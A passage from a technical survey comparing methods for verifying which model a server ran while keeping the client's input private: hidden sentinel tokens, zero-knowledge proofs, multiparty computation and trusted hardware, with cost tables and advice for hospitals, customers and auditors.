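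Combining private computation with checkable proofs takes a lot of computation. The toy scheme is insecure because anyone who knows a few inputs could work out the key. Secure schemes add small random errors and use long polynomials instead of single numbers. They also need frequent rounding and other steps to keep the errors small, and these steps are awkward to prove.

Encrypted inference is slow even without a proof. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recent system THOR needs about 10 minutes on a GPU to run BERT-Base, a 110-million-parameter language model, on 128 tokens. If a proof multiplied that time by 72 to 94, as FlashProve does for ordinary serving, one run would take 12 to 16 hours. The real factor could well be higher, since FlashProve does not have to prove operations on encrypted data.

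### Hiding a test inside the query

Pal and colleagues suggest an approach with much less overhead. If a private inference method already hides the client's input, the client can hide a test in that input. Their method hides a few test tokens inside a single prompt, whereas Fusion hides whole test samples among real queries. It assumes that the model's weights are public but that the client lacks the hardware to run the model.

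A trusted party first runs the model on many random sequences of three tokens and publishes the results. For each position, these are the logits, the scores the model gives to every possible next token. For each query, the client then does the following:

1. It picks one of the published sequences at random and inserts its three tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the prompt.
2. It sets the attention mask, which controls which tokens affect each other, so that the sentinels and the real prompt cannot influence one another.
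3. It sends the prompt and the mask through the private inference method.
4. It compares the logits at the sentinels' positions with the published ones.

The server cannot tell which tokens are sentinels, so it has to treat all of them alike or risk being caught. Three extra tokens add only about 2% to a 128-token prompt. The client can also choose all the positions in advance and check the results after the reply is complete, so it does not have to respond after every token.

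The test is very sensitive to changes in the model. Pal and colleagues measured the total difference between logits for models from the Llama and Qwen families. The table gives the largest difference for an unchanged model on a GPU, where rounding varies slightly, and the smallest for each altered model.

| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, rounding differences only | 4.08 | 10.91 |
| One step of further training | 471 | 1,090 |
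| Weight matrices reduced from rank 2,048 to 2,047 | 833 | 7,223 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| Another model from the same family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

They recommend accepting a difference of up to 15 or 20. That may be too strict for private inference, which usually runs on fixed-point numbers. Llama 3 models score about 128,000 possible tokens, so three positions produce about 385,000 logits. Rounding these to 12 binary places, a common precision, would alone produce a total difference of about 23. The trusted party would probably have to compute the published logits with the same arithmetic as the server.

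### Attacks on the hidden test

A server could try to guess which sequence the client picked. With 50,000 published sequences, the number Pal and colleagues sampled for each model, it has a one in 50,000 chance of guessing correctly. A longer list would lower that chance, but each entry for a Llama 3 model takes about 1.5 MB, so matching Conan's target of one in 1.1 trillion would require more than an exabyte of storage.

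The server could also guess where the sentinels are and run the right model only on those tokens. In a prompt of 100 tokens, there are about 177,000 possible sets of three positions. A more practical attack is to run the right model on a random half of the tokens, which includes all three sentinels about one time in eight.

Pal and colleagues acknowledge that a server can skip a single token with little risk, but note that this saves it little work. A malicious server may not care about saving work. The next word of the reply depends on the logits at the last position, and in a 100-token prompt that position is a sentinel only about 3% of the time. A server could falsify just that position and pass the test about 97% of the time.

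A second version of the protocol is meant to prevent this. The client also mixes one of 100 noise patterns into the real tokens. The server returns the model's final internal state at each position, and a small trained program recovers the noise from it. If a position no longer carries the right noise, the client rejects the answer. A server that invents a state without knowing the noise has a 1% chance of passing at that position.

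In tests on Llama-3.2-1B, the program recovered the noise correctly about 99% of the time, without making the model worse at predicting text. But the protocol requires a match at every position. If errors were independent, the client would wrongly reject an honest answer to a 128-token prompt about 72% of the time. The client could tolerate a few mismatches, but the server could then falsify a few positions without being detected.

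The experiments also used the same noise at every position in a prompt. Pal and colleagues say this does not affect security, but their bound assumes the server can only guess. A server working alone on encrypted data could copy the state from one position to another, and the copy would carry the right noise. For example, it could replace the last state with the one before it and usually pass the check, even though the client would get the wrong next word.

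### What the hidden test depends on

The test works only while the input stays private. With fully homomorphic encryption, a dishonest server cannot find the sentinels. With secret sharing among several servers, the test can expose dishonest servers as long as the servers do not all collude. If all of them collude, they can read the prompt, find the sentinels and answer those correctly. The client then loses both privacy and verification, whereas in the design by Wu, Homsi and Zhang it would lose only privacy.

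Although Pal and colleagues argue that their test removes the need to assume semi-honest servers, the private inference method must still keep the input private from malicious servers. Some semi-honest protocols stop protecting the input when a server deviates, as Chen and colleagues showed for DELPHI, and a server that can read the input can also find the sentinels.

Pal and colleagues timed Llama-2-7B running under SIGMA, a private two-party protocol, with a 128-token prompt. One new token took 22.1 seconds on a fast network, compared with 369.7 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same type of GPU. A 100-token reply took 2,260 seconds with SIGMA and 35,860 seconds with zkLLM, so SIGMA was about 16 times faster in both cases.

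The comparison for longer replies overstates zkLLM's proving time, because it counts a new proof for every token when one proof could cover the whole reply. zkLLM needs about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, so proving a 100-token reply from the smaller model should take less than that. The private method took almost 38 minutes. Its real advantages are that it hides the prompt, which zkLLM does not, and that the test adds almost no overhead for a client already using private inference.

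Trusted hardware would make the combination much faster, since it typically slows language models by only 5% to 10%. The client would still have to trust the hardware to hide the prompt, but could use the sentinels to check separately which model ran.

The method will probably detect a model swap, but it does not identify the model. Each sentinel is affected only by itself and the sentinels before it, so the test covers texts of at most three tokens. The sentinels would therefore miss a model that behaves normally on such short texts but differently on longer ones. The noise check might miss it too, because a slightly altered model may well carry the noise through unchanged. Authenticated weights would let the client detect any changed weight that the server used, whatever the input.

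For a secret model, the trusted party would need access to the weights, or the company would have to prove that the published logits came from its committed model. Pal and colleagues suggest checking the list with zero-knowledge proofs, which the company would need to produce only once for all its clients. However, publishing complete logits would reveal some information about the model's last layer.

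## Costs and guarantees compared

Systems that both hide the client's input and produce evidence for outsiders are still too slow or too limited for most uses. In practice, a client has to decide which of the two it needs more and how much speed and functionality it will give up to get it.

### Guarantees

The table compares private inference on committed weights, as in Conan, with zero-knowledge proofs of inference, as in FlashProve.

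| | Private inference on committed weights | Zero-knowledge proof of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the client's input from the server | Yes | No |
| Hides the weights from the client | Yes, if the client follows the protocol | Yes |
| Ties the answer to fixed weights | Yes | Yes |
| Who can check | The client that holds the key Δ | Anyone with the commitment |
| Gives evidence for a third party later | No | Yes |
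| Client must stay online | Yes, for every layer | No |
| If the server cheats | The client stops and gets no answer | The client has an answer but no valid proof |
| Cryptographic assumptions | Learning parity with noise, lattice-based encryption, oblivious transfer, hash functions | Hash functions, or elliptic curves and a secret α |

Both methods tie the answer to fixed weights, so a client that worries only about a swapped model can use either. A hospital that may not show its scans to the company can choose between them from the first row alone.

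Evidence for third parties matters if the client expects a dispute or has to answer to a regulator, and only a proof provides it.

Conan checks the server's work before the client gets the result, so the client never sees a false answer. A server that writes proofs normally sends the answer first and the proof minutes later, so a client that doesn't wait might act on an answer whose proof never arrives.

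The assumptions rarely decide the choice, though some clients will not want to rely on strangers having deleted α. Trusted hardware adds much less overhead than either method and can hide the input and attest to the weights, but the client must trust the chip maker. The overhead varies with use, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H200 loses the most speed on short inputs and small batches.

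### A thousand queries

Suppose a client wants to classify 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with Conan on the fast network. At 43.54 seconds and 1,510.10 MB per query, this takes

1,000 × 43.54 s = 43,540 s ≈ 12.1 hours, and
1,000 × 1,510.10 MB ≈ 1.51 TB.

The one-time set-up adds 71 seconds and 129 MB, which is less than 0.2% of the time and less than 0.01% of the data. These figures cover an accuracy proof on a single image, so a full accuracy test would add to them.

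Sending 1.51 TB at 584 MB per second takes 43 minutes, so the parties spend most of the 12 hours computing. Chen and colleagues used one processor thread, and more threads would considerably shorten the computation but not the transfer. On the slow network, the job takes 21 hours, including 9.5 for the transfer. A clinic with a 100-megabit-per-second connection would need about 34 hours just to move the data. Most of this data consists of garbled circuits, which the client creates and sends, so the transfer time depends mainly on the clinic's upload speed.

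The second column of the next table shows what FlashProve would need for 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each, calculated from its published speeds.

| | Conan, 1,000 small photographs | FlashProve, 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | About 12 hours, one thread per party (including transfer) | 2.6 hours on one H100 |
| Communication | 1.51 TB | 18.8 GB |
| Delay for one answer | 44 seconds, or 8 with preparation | None for the answer; one to four minutes for the proof |
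| One-time set-up | 71 seconds for each client | 39 minutes for all clients |
| Client's share | Encryption, garbled circuits and about as much plain arithmetic as the linear layers | 5.8 hours of checking on one thread |

Conan sends 80 times as much data as FlashProve, even though Conan's column is for a seven-layer image classifier and FlashProve's is for a language model with 400 billion parameters. Most of the extra data is needed to hide the input.

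The client's work differs in both kind and amount. According to Chen and colleagues, the client must do six ordinary multiplications and six encryptions or decryptions for each multiplication in a linear layer, although one encryption can cover many numbers. This work grows in proportion to the model's size, so a client with an old computer cannot leave the heavy computation to the server. FlashProve's client can check the proofs at any time, or check only a few of them.

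Preparing Conan's queries overnight would cut the wait for each photograph to about 8 seconds, but the total would rise to 15 hours and 3 TB.

### Private inference for language models

Conan has not run a language model, so the best guide to the time and data required is research on semi-honest protocols. Zhou and colleagues note that most evaluations of private inference stop at models the size of BERT. Chen and colleagues cite an evaluation of a larger model, LLaMA-7B, in which generating one token from an eight-token prompt took 13.87 minutes and 5.64 GB. At that rate, a 100-token reply would take about 23 hours.

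That figure comes from BumbleBee, a two-party system that uses homomorphic encryption for linear layers and secret sharing for the rest. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audited 62 private inference systems for transformers, including BumbleBee and three others that represent different approaches.

Puma splits the data among three servers that must not collude. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that it generates a LLaMA-7B token in less than five minutes. Das and colleagues use the time for the second token, 164 seconds, because it excludes reading the prompt.

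SIGMA uses function secret sharing, which replaces most of the messages in a non-linear layer with keys prepared in advance. Suppose the parties hold shares of 38 and want shares of ReLU(38), with numbers wrapping around at 101. A dealer has picked a random mask, 80, and given the parties shares of it. They add the mask to their number and reveal the total, 118, which wraps to 17. The dealer has also given each party a key for a version of ReLU shifted by 80. Each party separately evaluates its key on 17, and the two results are shares of 38.

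The parties can use each mask only once. If they masked 38 and 40 with the same 80, they would reveal 17 and 19, and both would learn that the hidden numbers differ by 2. SIGMA therefore needs hundreds of gigabytes of new keys for every query. The dealer must be independent, because a party that learned the masks could read all the hidden values.

NEXUS uses fully homomorphic encryption, so the client can send its encrypted input and go offline. It is reasonably fast only when it processes 32 queries together.

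| | BumbleBee | Puma | SIGMA | NEXUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who computes | Client and server | Three servers | Two parties, with a dealer's keys | The server alone |
| Time per token, 7 to 13 billion parameters | 832 s | 164 s | 23 to 38 s | 52 s in a batch of 32, about 28 minutes alone |
| Data per token | 5.6 GB | 2.1 GB | 12 to 19 GB, plus 255 to 419 GB of keys | – |
| Projected time per token, 70 billion | 2.3 hours | 27 minutes | 115 s | 4 hours alone |
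| Projected time per token, 405 billion | 13 hours | 2.6 hours | 384 s | 23 hours alone |

An ordinary server generates a token with a 70-billion-parameter model in tens of milliseconds, so Das and colleagues put the overhead at three to five orders of magnitude. SIGMA's reported times are by far the shortest, but they exclude transferring the keys. Moving its 255 GB of keys over a 9.4-gigabit connection takes about three and a half minutes, more than nine times as long as the 23 seconds of computation. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the keys would come to about 1.4 TB and take 20 minutes to transfer.

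Newer systems have reduced these overheads, though not by orders of magnitude. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) evaluates all the comparisons and table lookups for a non-linear function in two batches instead of designing a separate protocol for each function. On BERT and GPT-style models, this made inference 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than with SIGMA and the keys 20% to 24% smaller. If the same speed-up held for a 7-billion-parameter model, a token would take 15 to 19 seconds, still not counting the keys.

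The largest dense model in the audit to run with conventional cryptographic protection of the whole computation has 13 billion parameters, a size SIGMA reached in 2024. One newer system ran a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion parameters, but only about 2.8 billion are active for each token. Another reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the computation.

Some of these systems also protect less than Conan does. In FuseFSS, for example, the weights are public by default, and the protocol hides only the client's input.

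### Adding malicious security

Of the 62 systems in the audit, 55 assume semi-honest parties, only four are maliciously secure, and the security model of the other three is unclear. A hospital worried about a swapped model can't use a semi-honest system.

*Mosformer*, by Cheng, Xia and colleagues, presents a maliciously secure system for three servers, one of which may be corrupt. Like SIGMA, it evaluates non-linear functions with keys prepared in advance, but the servers make the keys themselves, without a dealer, and check that they are well formed. During inference, the servers do overlapping work on the same shares, so the honest ones can detect if the corrupt one deviates.

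To measure the overhead of this protection, Cheng and colleagues ran the system again without the checks. They also ran BumbleBee on the same machines. The table gives times on a fast local network for one pass through BERT-base with 128 input tokens and one through GPT-2 with 64. Each model has a little over 100 million parameters.

| | Preparation | Answering | Total time | Total data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
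| BERT, Mosformer, malicious | 548 s | 59 s | 607 s | 72.0 GB |
| BERT, Mosformer, semi-honest | 323 s | 20 s | 343 s | 41.6 GB |
| BERT, BumbleBee, semi-honest | None | 185 s | 185 s | 6.4 GB |
| GPT-2, Mosformer, malicious | 274 s | 39 s | 313 s | 36.7 GB |
| GPT-2, Mosformer, semi-honest | 160 s | 10 s | 170 s | 20.6 GB |
| GPT-2, BumbleBee, semi-honest | None | 124 s | 124 s | 2.8 GB |

Malicious security makes answering three to four times slower, but it adds only about 80% to the total time because preparation takes up most of that total. Once the keys are ready, Mosformer answers faster than semi-honest two-party systems, a result Cheng and colleagues emphasise. With preparation included, it takes 3.3 times as long as BumbleBee on BERT and sends 11 times as much data.

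The three-server design also changes whom the client has to trust. If the company runs two of the servers, it can read the input and change the weights. The hospital would need at least two operators that it believes will not work together, and the company would have to agree to give them shares of its model.

Cheng and colleagues describe maliciously secure transformer inference between two parties as an open problem, but two systems have made progress on it. *SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) uses function secret sharing to provide malicious security for two parties. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shortens the keys and runs BERT and GPT models 1.49 to 2.69 times faster than SHARK. For BERT-base, it also cuts communication by two thirds. Neither party can be allowed to generate the keys alone, so the two still have to use a dealer or run another protocol first.

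These protocols do not by themselves prevent input substitution, so the server would still have to commit to its weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, a commitment like Conan's would add a one-time transfer of 38.5 GB per client, which is less than a tenth of the size of the keys that SIGMA needs for one query on its largest model.

Even without it, the protocols are too slow for most language models. Cheng and colleagues conclude that running modern language models under cryptographic protection is still impractical.

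### Why the figures are not like for like

Sable proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, and BumbleBee takes 832 seconds to generate one token. Proving and generating are different tasks, so the 37,000-fold difference in time per token does not measure how much faster proofs are.

One reason is that the two figures count tokens differently. A proof covers both the prompt and the reply, so its speed is the total number of tokens in both divided by the time. Researchers usually report private inference as the time for each new token, and proofs look much slower by that measure. FlashProve needs 58.8 seconds to prove a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt, while SIGMA generated one in 22.1 seconds after a 128-token prompt in the tests described earlier. But one proof can cover a whole reply, while a private protocol has to run again for every token. FlashProve checks only one token by default,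 whereas Sable checks the entire reply.

The hardware differs too. Chen and colleagues ran Conan on a single CPU thread, BumbleBee uses CPUs, and SIGMA, FlashProve and Sable use GPUs. A GPU version of Conan might be many times faster, at least for the linear layers.

The systems also use different number formats. Shorter numbers mean less work, but a system that is faster because of them may be running a slightly worse model. Conan uses 44-bit numbers, FlashProve starts from 4-bit weights, and Sable multiplies 8-bit numbers. In Mosformer, switching to shorter numbers for the non-linear layers reduced the running time of a basic transformer by 30% and its communication by 25%, but the same change raised GPT-2's perplexity from 0.3% to 2.4% above the original model's.

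Above all, the methods provide different guarantees. FlashProve and Sable let the server see the prompt. BumbleBee and SIGMA hide it but do not stop a malicious server from changing the model. Conan does both, but Chen and colleagues have tested it only on small image classifiers.

Private inference systems are also hard to compare with each other. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of systems in their audit for differences in the threat model, the network, the model and what the reported performance figures include. Only one pair matched on every point, because one team had reimplemented the other's system. Even those two teams disagree about whether the client's preparation should count toward the total time. The performance figures in this section are therefore good enough to tell seconds from hours, but not to rank two systems that differ by a factor of two.

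### Cheaper checks when the weights are public

Much of the overhead comes from hiding the weights. If the model is open, the client can check the server's work with far less cryptography. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) has the server do the matrix multiplications, while the client does the rest locally, such as attention and activation functions.

The client could check a multiplication as Conan does, by comparing random combinations of the rows and outputs, but combining all the rows takes as long as doing the multiplication. Maverick avoids this by extending the matrix in advance with an error-correcting code. In the earlier example, the rows are (5, 7) and (6, 9), the inputs are 2 and 4, and the correct outputs are 38 and 48. A very simple code might add the sum of the two rows, (11, 16), and the first row plus twice the second, (17, 25).

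Suppose the server claims 39 and 48. The client extends them by the same rule and gets 39, 48, 87 and 135. The correct values are 38, 48, 86 and 134, so one false output changes three of the four entries. If the client picks the third row at random, it computes 11·2 + 16·4 = 86, which does not match 87. The real code is much longer, and the client combines enough randomly chosen rows to make the chance of missing an error negligible. The model and the code are public, so anyone can verify the extended matrix.

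The server does almost no extra work. Over a connection with a 10-millisecond round trip, a laptop without a separate GPU generated and checked 7 to 15 tokens per second with Llama 4, the 400-billion-parameter model that FlashProve also uses. A desktop with a 16 GB GPU did 24 to 33. The client goes back to floating-point numbers between multiplications, so Maverick loses little accuracy. Its version of Llama 4 had a perplexity within 0.2% of the original's.

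Maverick can also hide the prompt. The client adds a random mask to each input, then uses another table, which anyone can prepare in advance, to remove the mask's effect from the result. On Qwen2.5-72B, the client's work took 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, not counting the preparation of the masks, but the client in that test was an H200 GPU in the same data centre as the server.

Every masked multiplication needs its own round trip, so inference slows as the distance between client and server grows. Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers, so with four round trips per layer at 10 milliseconds each, a client would wait about 3 seconds per token for the network alone. That is slow for a conversation, but much faster than any of the systems that also hide the weights.

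### Choosing a method

**A hospital that has to hide its records** gets the right guarantees from Conan if the model is a small image classifier with secret weights. The hospital can run the scans overnight, but it should plan for far more than 12 hours per 1,000 scans, because medical images are much larger than CIFAR-10 photographs and need bigger networks. It will also have no evidence to show anyone else.

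Even the semi-honest systems take between 23 seconds and 14 minutes per token to run a secret language model that is small by today's standards. For now, a hospital that wants a language model to read patient records should probably use trusted hardware or run an open model on its own machines. Maverick's private mode may become a third option for hospitals that have a GPU and a fast connection to the provider.

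A customer who does not mind the provider seeing its prompts does not need private inference. If the model is open, Maverick checks every answer at a usable speed and adds almost nothing to the provider's costs. If the weights are secret, the customer needs a zero-knowledge proof such as FlashProve's. Because these proofs are expensive, the customer could request them only for a random sample of answers and any very important ones.

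An outside auditor usually has to convince other people, so it needs evidence they can check for themselves. Sable suits open models because its proofs cover complete replies and an auditor can handle files of several hundred megabytes. For secret models, FlashProve hides the weights but limits the length of the text. In both cases, the auditor should send its own test prompts, because a proof about a customer's request would normally require the customer to reveal that request.

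An auditor could also send hidden test images through Conan, but others would have to trust its report of the results. The findings would apply to the hospital's model only if the auditor and the hospital had both checked their authenticated weights against the same public commitment.
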